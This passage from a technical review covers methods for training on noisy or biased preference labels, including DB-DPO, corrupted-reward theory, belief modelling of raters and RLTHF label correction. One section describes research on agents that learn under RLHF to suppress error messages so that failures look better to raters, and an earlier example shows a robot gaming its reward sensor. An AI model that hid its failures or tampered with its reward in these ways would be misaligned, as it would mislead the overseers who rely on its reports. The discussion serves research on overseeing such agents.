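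WL-AC's guarantee is therefore weakest when errors are concentrated in a hard set, which is where a difference classifier works best. Chen and colleagues also recommend the earlier method when a simple, accurate flag is available. In practice, they set the ratio to 1 whatever its true value. If that is too low, the loss estimate is noisier but still unbiased, as long as every disputed item has some chance of reaching the expert.

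They tested the practical version on corrupted MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with various distortions added. A small neural network learned to read digits covered in speckled noise, receiving them in blocks of 1,000. The researchers kept 600 of the 60,000 training images for validation and averaged results over five random seeds. They first made weak labels by replacing a share of the true labels at random. When this share was below half, WL-AC reached the same accuracy with up to 80% fewer trusted labels. At higher noise levels, it did about as well as labelling random images. At exactly half, it lost some of the benefit of choosing uncertain images, perhaps because the weak labels were neither good enough to use nor bad enough to reject quickly.

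In a more realistic test, the weak labels came from networks trained on other versions of the digits, such as undistorted or blurred ones. WL-AC needed about 40% as many trusted labels as random labelling, and 56% as many as an active learner without weak labels. Such networks make systematic errors, so this result is better evidence for preference learning than the test with random noise. The evidence is still limited, because every digit has one correct label that an expert can read at a glance.

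### Corrections for preference data

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the same kind of correction to preference labels. Their cheap labeller is an AI judge, a language model that chooses between two responses, and their trusted labels come from humans. They adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without first fitting a reward model. Their version, DB-DPO, computes the training loss on N pairs that the judge has labelled, then corrects it with n pairs that have both kinds of label:

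$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} \ell(\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} \omega\,\big[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\big]$$

Here ẑ is the judge's label and z is the human's. The second sum estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss. The weight ω corrects for the fact that the two sets of responses may come from different models. It counts pairs more heavily if they are common among the judge's pairs but rare among the human-labelled ones.

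In the sharper of the two bounds, the human labels contribute an error proportional to √(d/n), where d is the rate at which the judge disagrees with humans and n is the number of human labels. For the same error, a judge that disagrees with humans on 8% of pairs therefore needs a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 32%.

Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO with judges they had deliberately biased. A fifth of the labels were trusted, and the ordinary DPO baseline trained on trusted and biased labels together without correcting for the bias. The last three columns show how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response.

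| Task | Bias added to the judge | Judge's agreement with trusted labels | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, every label trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Prefers the response listed first | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Prefers longer responses | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Prefers text it would be likely to write | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

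DB-DPO closed between about 30% and 55% of the gap to training with only trusted labels. For summaries, it also beat the mixed baseline by 69.5% to 67.1% when only 5% of labels were trusted. However, the "human" labels in these tests came from models. A sentiment classifier labelled the film reviews, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 provided the labels for the other two tasks. Haiku also scored the summaries and dialogues. When an OpenAI model that had no part in the training scored the summaries instead, the advantage at 5% shrank to 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

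The main comparisons also lack a policy trained on the trusted fifth alone, so they do not show whether the biased judge helped. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it did. The paper uses a similar correction to estimate an average rating, such as how often one model beats another. A cheap rater reduces the cost of this estimate only if its mean squared error is below the variance of the trusted ratings, and by a larger margin if the cheap rater isn't free. For yes-or-no labels, that variance is at most 0.25, so a judge that disagrees on more than a quarter of pairs does not reduce the cost. The three judges in the table disagreed on 33 to 37%. This rule applies to estimating an average rather than training a policy, so it does not settle whether the biased judge helped.

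Xia and colleagues leave open how to choose which pairs humans should label. Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out the best rule for estimating averages, which is to make the chance of asking the expert about an item proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on it, up to a limit of 1. Suppose cheap raters mislabel 49% of a hard set that holds 10% of comparisons, and 1% of the rest. The square roots are 0.7 and 0.1, so a hard comparison should be seven times as likely to reach the expert. With a budget to check 5% of comparisons, the company should check about 22% of the hard ones and 3% of the others. This reduces the variance from the correction by 56% compared with checking 5% of both groups.

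An imperfect flag does less harm here than in Zhang and Chaudhuri's method. Each unmarked comparison still has a 3% chance of being sent to the expert, and the ones sent are given a weight of about 32. When the flag misses a difference, the estimate therefore becomes noisier but not biased.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between language models' replies. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 over 1,073 comparisons, using a small model as the cheap rater and the majority of ten judgements by a larger model as the expert. To estimate the win rate with a typical error of five percentage points, their method needed about 40% of the budget that the expert alone required. Most of the saving came from the correction. Choosing which items to check added little, except on a subset that the researchers had selected to contain only very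 easy and very hard comparisons. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends such corrections to rankings of many models, where earlier answers influence which pair of models people compare next.

Choosing items for the expert would often have been much more valuable if the cheap rater's true error on each item had been known. Angelopoulos and colleagues had to estimate that error from the cheap rater's confidence. If the rater gave one response a probability g of winning, they took its expected squared error to be g(1 − g). For a rater that is 95% sure of the schoolbook story about wings, the estimate is 0.05, although the actual squared error is 0.90. The aeroplane question would then go to the engineer about a quarter as often as it should.

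## When knowing where labels are wrong does not say what is right

Suppose the company with the assistant for schoolchildren has a perfect calibration oracle but no engineer to ask. The oracle marks the aeroplane question, so the learner can discount the raters' preference for B. If it drops their labels, nothing moves the policy away from the reference policy on this question, and the reference policy may favour either answer. If it reverses them, it gets this question right only by luck.

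Feedback can be misspecified even where raters favour the better response, because they may favour it too weakly. Reversing their labels would then turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. The oracle gives the same answers whether majorities are wrong on 60 of 100 marked questions or on only 40, but reversing all 100 majority labels leaves 40 errors in the first case and 60 in the second.

### Judging a state from several places

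Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied an agent that moves between states and reads a reward in each. The reading depends on the true reward r(s) through a corruption function, which can differ from state to state:

$$\hat r(s) = C_s\big(r(s)\big)$$

In a sound state, the function leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum regardless of the true reward.

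If any corruption is possible, the readings carry no information about the true rewards. Suppose the shower reads 1 and the kitchen reads 0, and the readings are either both right or exactly reversed. Over 100 steps, a robot that always stands in the shower gets a total reward of 100 if the readings are right and 0 if they are reversed. A robot that splits its time evenly gets 50 either way. Any strategy's totals in the two cases add up to 100, so in at least one case it falls short of the best strategy by 50 or more. Everitt and colleagues generalize this in a no-free-lunch theorem. When every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst strategy.

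Limiting the number of corrupt states does not help much by itself. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. The true rewards of the highest and lowest states may be swapped, in which case an agent that settles in the state with the highest observed reward loses 0.99 at every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can lose as much even if it knows about the possible corruption and maximises the expected true reward. It still ends up preferring some observed reward, and it cannot tell from its observations whether the state with that reward is corrupt.

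Flagging the two corrupt states would be enough to solve this agent's problem. It could avoid both and settle in the state that reads 0.99, losing only 0.01 per step, without learning what the flagged states are worth. An assistant that answers questions can't avoid flagged cases in this way. When a child asks about the aeroplane, the assistant has to choose an answer or pass the question to someone else.

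To find the true reward of a corrupt state, the agent needs another source of information about it. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can receive a report about the reward of another. They assume that corruption depends on the state where the agent receives the report, not on the state the report describes. For example, a robot whose sensor gets wet in the shower may misjudge the kitchen's reward from there but not from the hall.

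Let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. The agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can always get from any state to any other, and if each state meets at least one of these conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from a state that is known to be sound.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. Among 2q + 1 reports, at most q are wrong, and the q + 1 or more correct ones all agree. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every report, so the time bound is very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and 3 steps between the most distant states, the bound is about 49 million steps.

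A two-state example shows how ordinary and decoupled feedback differ. Each state's true reward is 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. The last row adds a flag to ordinary feedback.

| Feedback | Report from state 1 | Report from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 is 0, state 2 is 1 | State 1 is 0, state 2 is 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | State 1 is 0 | State 2 is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
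| Ordinary, with a flag on state 2 | State 1 is 0 | State 2 is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other pair of rewards would mean that both states are corrupt, which the limit rules out. Two observers are enough here because they agree, but if they disagreed about state 1, the agent would need a third. From the flag, the agent can learn the reward of state 1 but not that of state 2, because a sensor stuck at 1 is corrupt even when the true reward is 1.

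When at most q observers are corrupt, a flag that identifies them does reduce the number of observers the agent needs, from 2q + 1 to q + 1. At least one of those q + 1 must be sound, and the flag shows which.

In preference learning, the observers could be panels of raters with different schooling. The majority of panels gets the aeroplane question right if the raters on at most one panel in three were taught the schoolbook story about wings, but gets it wrong if those on two in three were. The labels can't be used to tell how many panels share the mistake. Everitt and colleagues note that their limit on corruption suits faulty sensors, and that errors of human judgement probably call for different assumptions.

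### Preferences and errors in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot separate raters' errors from their preferences using behaviour alone, however many choices it observes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and contains all the person's knowledge, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

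Take a rater who always picks B on the aeroplane question. At least four descriptions fit:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sensibly, but with a false belief about wings |
| An easy story | Sensibly, with a full knowledge of the physics |
| Accuracy | By always picking the answer they value less |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |

A company that wants to give raters what they value should train its assistant to answer A under some of these descriptions and B under another. The general theorem holds because, for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is, so every reward function is compatible with everything the person does. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data cannot help. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards applies here too.

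The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour together determine it, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour, but some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that lists what the person does. Another assumes perfect rationality and gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

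If a planner p with reward R explains a person's behaviour, so does a planner that negates its reward and then acts as p would, paired with the reward −R. The second pair also takes only a few extra characters of code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward function from its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the description most people would call reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

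They argue that penalising slow programs would not remove the absurd pairs, since these can run almost as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward function would not help either, because each absurd pair already has one or the other. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard examples, but an observer could still split the situations into two groups and use a different absurd pair in each. One could design a programming language in which the true description is very short, but that would require already knowing the description.

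A more practical objection is that people work out each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this because they share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest ones might be enough.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an observer could read its code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. But this works only if the observer can tell what the variables in the code stand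 for, and the equivalent is much harder to do with a brain.

For the aeroplane question, the company could explain the physics to the raters and see whether they switch to A. If they do, we can conclude that they wanted accuracy all along only by assuming that people choose better when they know more. Few would dispute this assumption, but the raters' choices cannot establish it.

The calibration oracle supplies an assumption of the same kind. It identifies the contexts where the planner is reliable, which rules out the mirror image there and lets the learner recover the reward. On the hard set, the planner remains unknown, so the reward there could still be any function. Assuming that raters are mostly right overall does not determine the reward there either. If the hard set holds 1% of contexts, raters who are right on 90% of the rest have an overall accuracy of 89.1% when they are always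 wrong on the hard set and 90.1% when they are always right on it.

The learner can infer more if it assumes that raters want the same things on every question. It might learn from ordinary questions that they value accuracy more than ease, and apply that to the aeroplane question. It would then have to work out for itself which explanation of flight is accurate, since the raters' labels are no guide to that.

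### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes the learner knows why raters are mistaken. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who judge an AI agent by a log that leaves out part of what it did. From a log o, a rater forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, where s is a possible sequence of events. The rater then values the log at the average return of those sequences, the return G(s) being the sum of the rewards along the way:

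$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Choices between logs follow the Bradley-Terry model, with these values in place of the true returns.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that depends on it. The attempt works half the time. Success gives a return of 11, stopping after the driver gives 1, and a failure that appears in the log gives −4. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, for a return of −5. When the log does not mention CUDA, raters think it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried, so they value the log at (−5 + 1)/2, or −2.

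A hidden failure therefore looks better to raters than an open one. To them, suppressing errors seems to be worth 4.5 on average and leaving errors visible seems to be worth 3.5, but the true values are 3.0 and 3.5. Ordinary RLHF trains the agent to hide its failures unless raters put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, where an agent gives up some true reward to convince sceptical raters that it has done its work. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation and the RLHF policy does not maximise true reward, that policy has at least one of these faults.

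Dropping the labels on ambiguous logs would waste information that a learner can use if it knows what raters believe. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs Python and then, if it chooses, the NumPy package. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so its log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. The following returns fit the example:

| What the agent did | What the log shows | Return |
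|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Tried NumPy without Python | An error | −1 |
| Installed Python, then failed with NumPy | Python, then an error | 0 |
| Installed Python only | Python | 1 |
| Installed Python and NumPy | Python | 6 |

Suppose raters who see only the Python message are 90% sure that NumPy is there too. They value that log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. A learner that doesn't account for what the raters can't see assigns a value of 5.5 to stopping after Python, and trains the agent to skip NumPy.

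A learner given the 90% figure can recover the correct returns for two outcomes that no rater could tell apart. The two logs with an error differ only in whether the agent first installed Python, and their values differ by 1, so stopping after installing Python is worth 1 more than doing nothing. The learner can then solve 0.9w + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, where w is the return of installing both, and get w = 6.

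The CUDA example has no such solution. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and no other log involves either kind of success. If raters think the two equally likely, a learner can infer only the average of the two returns, which is 11, from their choices. Returns of 11 for both fit the labels, but so do 21 for success with suppression and 1 for success without it. A learner that chooses 21 and 1 trains the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the raters and unlimited labels.

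The general condition involves two sets of changes to the return function. The first contains changes that average to zero under the raters' belief for every log, so the raters' choices don't reveal them. The second contains changes that can come from summing rewards over states. Lang and colleagues prove that the labels determine the return function, up to a constant, exactly when zero is the only change in both sets. They call any nonzero changes in both sets the ambiguity. The NumPy example has no ambiguity because the reward for installing Python is the same in every sequence.

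Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, whose exact choice probabilities they gave to the learner. Across four settings of the two examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while learning with the correct belief model found it in three. The latter failed in one CUDA case and succeeded in another, although the return function was ambiguous in both. They attributed the success to luck.

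When there is no ambiguity, they prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered returns, although the size of the effect varies. If the learner in the NumPy example assumes 80% instead of 90%, it puts the return of installing both at 6.6 instead of 6. If raters are only 10% sure that NumPy is there and the learner assumes 20%, it puts the return at 3.5 instead of 6. The error is larger in the second case because the labels carry little information about an outcome that raters think is unlikely.

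A belief model is much more detailed than a flag, and the company would need a way to obtain one. Raters also don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only raters' expectations about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work. A simpler remedy for the CUDA task is to show raters the commands as well as the log. Where full views are expensive, developers could combine a few of them with many cheaper partial ones.

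### Training against the worst labeller nearby

A developer who can neither locate the errors nor model them can still limit the damage. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, train a policy to do well under the worst labelling within a set distance of the observed one. Their "oracle" is the source of the preference labels, not a calibration oracle.

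They start from SAIL, an existing method for online preference learning, in which the policy generates the responses that raters compare. Like DPO, it needs no separate reward model. A policy implies a reward difference u between two responses, given by how far it has moved from the reference policy:

$$u = \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right]$$

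If raters choose A with probability p, the expected loss on the comparison is −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u), where σ is the logistic function. Li and colleagues suppose that the ideal probability may lie anywhere within a radius δ of p, and minimise the largest loss in that range. Finding it is easy. The losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly u, so the worst labelling moves a probability of δ to the more costly label and adds δ|u|. Averaging over all comparisons gives

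$$L_{\text{worst}} = L + \delta\; \mathbb{E}\,|u|$$

The method therefore amounts to ordinary training with a penalty for strong preferences.

For a single comparison with a fixed p, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best policy treats a split of p as if it were δ closer to even, and treats any split within δ of even as a tie. The table below shows the chance that the trained policy picks the response most raters preferred when λ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

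| Raters who prefer the response | δ = 0 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 88% | 50% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

On the aeroplane question, where 55% of raters prefer B, a radius of 0.05 is enough to stop the policy from learning the mistake. Caution can return the policy to where it started, but no radius makes it prefer A, because caution adds no information about which answer is right.

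Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm ends close to a point where small changes barely reduce the worst-case loss, though this point need not be the best policy overall. The proof applies to policies that choose from a finite list of responses and whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, apart from a normalising term. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The theorem does not bound the true reward. It also requires that, in every comparison, the radius be smaller than the share of raters who choose the less popular response. If raters ever split 95 to 5, the theorem covers only radii below 0.05. The larger radii in the table require cutting the range off at 0 and 1, which the experiments also allow for.

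Those experiments are small and synthetic. Each prompt has 12 fixed responses, and the simulated raters lean towards a stylistic feature when it conflicts with the true reward. With an error of up to 0.075 in the choice probabilities and a matching radius, cautious training lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under the ideal labels from 0.6923 to 0.6931. Both losses moved in the same directions for errors of 0.05 and 0.10, in all ten runs of each.

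The figure 0.6931 is also the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a policy identical to the reference. Ordinary training had changed the odds between two responses by an average factor of about 1.6, while cautious training changed them by about 0.25%, so the cautious policy was robust because it had learned almost nothing. A standard penalty for departing from the reference policy, once tuned, did nearly as well, with a worst-case loss of 0.6933. To keep the true reward within 0.001 of what ordinary training achieved, Li and colleagues had to choose a radius one-fortieth of the actual error. They say the choice of radius depends on how much risk a developer will accept.

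The same radius applies to every comparison, so when the errors are concentrated in a small region, it is larger than most comparisons need. Suppose that 95% of raters prefer the worse response on a hard set holding 1% of comparisons, and 73% prefer the better response on the rest. With the same λ and reference policy as in the table, ordinary training picks the worse response on about 1% of comparisons. Protecting the hard set takes a radius of 0.45, which also erases the ordinary preferences and leaves the policy wrong half the time. If a flag let the developer apply that radius to the hard set alone, the policy would be wrong on 0.5% of comparisons.

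On these figures, ignoring the hard set is far better than guarding against it everywhere. That changes when a system can act to reach the states it misvalues. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the setting valued at 0 causes a collision. An agent that agrees with them on the first three but values the collision at 1 will cause the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a single misvalued state can make the worst outcome certain in the limit of strong optimisation. The theorem shows that such an error can exist, but not that training is likely to produce it. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so an agent with one such error could pass a test that tolerates disagreement on as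 few as 0.1% of them.

Cross and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues both discuss the quantiliser, a form of caution that suits this case better than a uniform radius. A quantiliser picks at random from the top share of options by its own estimate, instead of taking the best one. If one of the 1,024 settings, the collision, is misvalued and the agent picks from the top 10%, it chooses the collision about once in 102 times. But it also usually misses the best setting. With a flag on the misvalued setting, the agent could exclude it and take the best of the rest.

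## Choosing which comparisons people should label

Many developers now have a language model label most of their preference data. Its labels cost far less than people's, but it makes systematic mistakes of its own, such as favouring longer answers. A developer who can afford only some human labels has to decide which labeller to use for each comparison, which researchers call routing. Zhang and Chaudhuri studied the same problem with a cheap labeller and an expert, whose roles here are filled by the language model and people, respectively.

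Two systems built for preference data estimate where the model's labels fail. HyPER, from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts which kinds of comparisons benefit from human labels. RLTHF, from Microsoft, looks for individual labels that conflict with a reward model's scores.

### Predicting which mix of labels works best

HyPER learns from comparisons labelled by both people and a language model. The institute collected MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 such comparisons, for this purpose (Miranda 2024, *Hybrid preferences*). Every comparison has labels from GPT-4 and from people recruited online. Four people judged each pair, and 189 took part in all (Zhang, Wang and colleagues 2024, *Diverging Preferences*).

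With such data a developer could train a difference classifier to predict where GPT-4 and people disagree. HyPER predicts something else, which is how good a reward model will be if people label some comparisons and GPT-4 labels the rest:

1. Describe every comparison by features, such as the length of the prompt, the complexity of the request and the similarity of the two responses.
2. Create a range of mixes that send different comparisons to people. Train a reward model on each mix and measure its accuracy on RewardBench.
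3. Fit a regression that predicts this accuracy from the number of comparisons with each feature that went to people.
4. Simulate many more mixes and choose the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

Only the second step requires training reward models, so the fourth can consider far more mixes than anyone could afford to test. The regression is quadratic. For a single feature it has the form

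$$\hat{s}(n) = b_0 + b_1 n + b_2 n^2$$

where n is the number of comparisons with that feature that people label. Suppose that n counts physics comparisons in hundreds, and that the fitted values are 70, 0.4 and −0.01. The predicted accuracy is 70% with no human labels, rises to 74% when people label 2,000 comparisons, and is back at 70% when they label 4,000. Because the curve can turn down, the best mix may leave part of the budget for human labels unspent.

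Miranda reports that on MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels gave a better reward model than human labels alone. Mixes for three other preference datasets showed a similar pattern. The conference paper that followed in 2025 reports a gain of 7 to 13% on RewardBench over using only human or only model labels, and a gain of 2 to 3% in best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one of several sampled answers.

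The smaller gain probably better reflects practical value, because HyPER chooses its mix to do well on RewardBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks.

The 37% figure also leaves out the labels needed to fit the regression. People had to label all of MultiPref first, so the saving begins with the next dataset and depends on the regression still being accurate there.

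Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, gained most from human labels. Miranda suggests that GPT-4 handles simple prompts well enough, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model.

HyPER distinguishes comparisons only by their features. If GPT-4 mislabels 800 of 2,000 physics comparisons and no other feature separates these from the rest, the regression predicts the same accuracy no matter which 800 physics comparisons people label. A random 800 would include only about 320 of the mislabeled ones.

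### Finding labels that a reward model contradicts

RLTHF tries to pick out the individual mistakes, and it needs no human labels to begin. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every comparison from a written description of what makes a good response. They trained a reward model on those labels and then scored the same comparisons with it. The reward gap of a comparison is

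$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

where "chosen" and "rejected" refer to GPT-4o's label. A negative gap means that the reward model prefers the response GPT-4o rejected.

A reward model can contradict its training labels because it has to give similar responses similar scores. Suppose it cannot distinguish between 100 comparisons, each pairing a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one, and GPT-4o prefers the accurate answer in 75 of them. The reward model must assign the same difference in reward to all 100, and the Bradley-Terry fit is the logarithm of 75/25, or 1.10 in favour of the accurate answer. The 25 wrong labels therefore have a gap of −1.10. In effect, a negative gap marks a label that disagrees with most of the labels on similar comparisons.

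As with Condorcet's voters, the result depends on whether the majority is right.

| Share of similar comparisons labelled wrongly | Gap on the wrong labels | Gap on the right labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 2.94 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| 95% | 2.94 | −2.94 |

When GPT-4o mislabels most comparisons of some kind, the reward model learns the mistake. Its gaps then make the wrong labels look correct and the correct ones look suspect, especially where GPT-4o errs most consistently. A reward model that has memorised every label fails differently, because none of its gaps is negative.

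RLTHF works in rounds:

1. Sort the comparisons from the largest gap to the smallest and plot the gaps as a curve. Find the two points where the curve bends sharply, which Xu and colleagues call the elbow and the knee. Labels before the elbow are probably right, and labels after the knee are doubtful.
2. If a gap is at least as far below zero as the elbow is above it, reverse the label without asking anyone.
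3. Starting from that cut-off, have people label the next most doubtful comparisons, up to 4% of the data.
4. Build a new training set. Include each human label four times, so that the many machine labels don't drown it out. Add the machine labels that lie safely before the knee, with a margin that narrows over the rounds.
5. Train a new reward model on this set, score all the comparisons again, and start the next round.

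Before the first round, people check a tiny sample of the labels with the largest gaps, in case GPT-4o has misunderstood the task altogether.

The automatic reversal could replace a correct label on the aeroplane question with a wrong one. GPT-4o may well choose A, the correct answer. But if its labels on similar questions usually favour the tidier and more confident answer, the reward model can score B far enough above A for RLTHF to reverse the label. The training data then favours B, and no person has looked at the question.

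### What RLTHF achieved, and with whose labels

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues, and on TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's initial labels were 74.7% accurate, and RLTHF raised the accuracy to 89.6%. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The final reward model then labelled each whole dataset, and new reward models trained on those labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

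RLTHF used human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR, but it collected them all from a quarter of each dataset, where they made up 24% and 28% of the labels. On HH-RLHF, that is about 9,700 human labels in a set of 40,000 comparisons. If GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of those comparisons, the set contains about 10,200 mistakes, so RLTHF used nearly one human label per mistake. On TL;DR, it used more human labels than there were mistakes, about 6,500 against 4,900. The low overall percentages therefore come largely from applying the final model's judgements to the other three quarters of the data, where nobody corrected anything.

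Xu and colleagues found that each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, when RLTHF chose the comparisons as when they were chosen at random. If people had labelled a random 6% of HH-RLHF, they would have corrected only about 1.5% of the labels.

They also switched off parts of the system, this time with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the first labeller.

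| After five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no margin before the knee | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full system | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the rounds barely improved on the starting accuracies of 75.0% and 74.7%, which is consistent with the data-processing argument about flags made from the same labels. The middle row is more surprising, because people had labelled a fifth of the working set by then. Their labels barely helped when each counted only once among many uncorrected ones. Collecting the labels over several rounds also beat collecting them all at once, by up to 4.2 percentage points.

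The weakest part of the evidence is the source of the "human" labels. During these tests, the system looked up labels in the existing datasets instead of asking people, and Xu and colleagues had first changed those labels because they considered many of them wrong. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that it contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. The tests therefore treat this one reward model's preference as the correct answer to every comparison.

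The tests therefore measure how little annotation RLTHF needs to reproduce a reward model's labels. This is easier than reproducing people's choices, because another reward model can represent those labels well and the simulated annotator never makes mistakes. Real annotators like those who labelled HH-RLHF would disagree with that reward model about a quarter of the time, and RLTHF would copy each of their answers four times into the next training set.

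Xu and colleagues justify the change by its effect on trained policies. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels, then measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
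| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling in both cases. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over the reversed labels are modest. The last two rows suggest that the reversals did more good than harm on HH-RLHF, as measured by one AI judge.

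*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) gives independent evidence on both the reward gap and reversing labels, although it did not test RLTHF itself. It compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method trains eight reward models on a dataset, averages their reward gaps, and removes or reverses the labels with the smallest averages. Another uses six public reward models, without training them further on the dataset, and removes or reverses a label when a majority of them contradict it. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to policies trained on the cleaned data.

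| Dataset | No cleaning | Small gap, removed | Small gap, reversed | Majority against, removed | Majority against, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged labels usually worked better than reversing them. The outside models' flags were also better than those from models trained on the suspect labels, which may have learned some of the dataset's mistakes. The scores come from another reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the six that voted. RLTHF is also more cautious because it reverses only the most extreme labels, while Yeh and Li reversed at least 10%.

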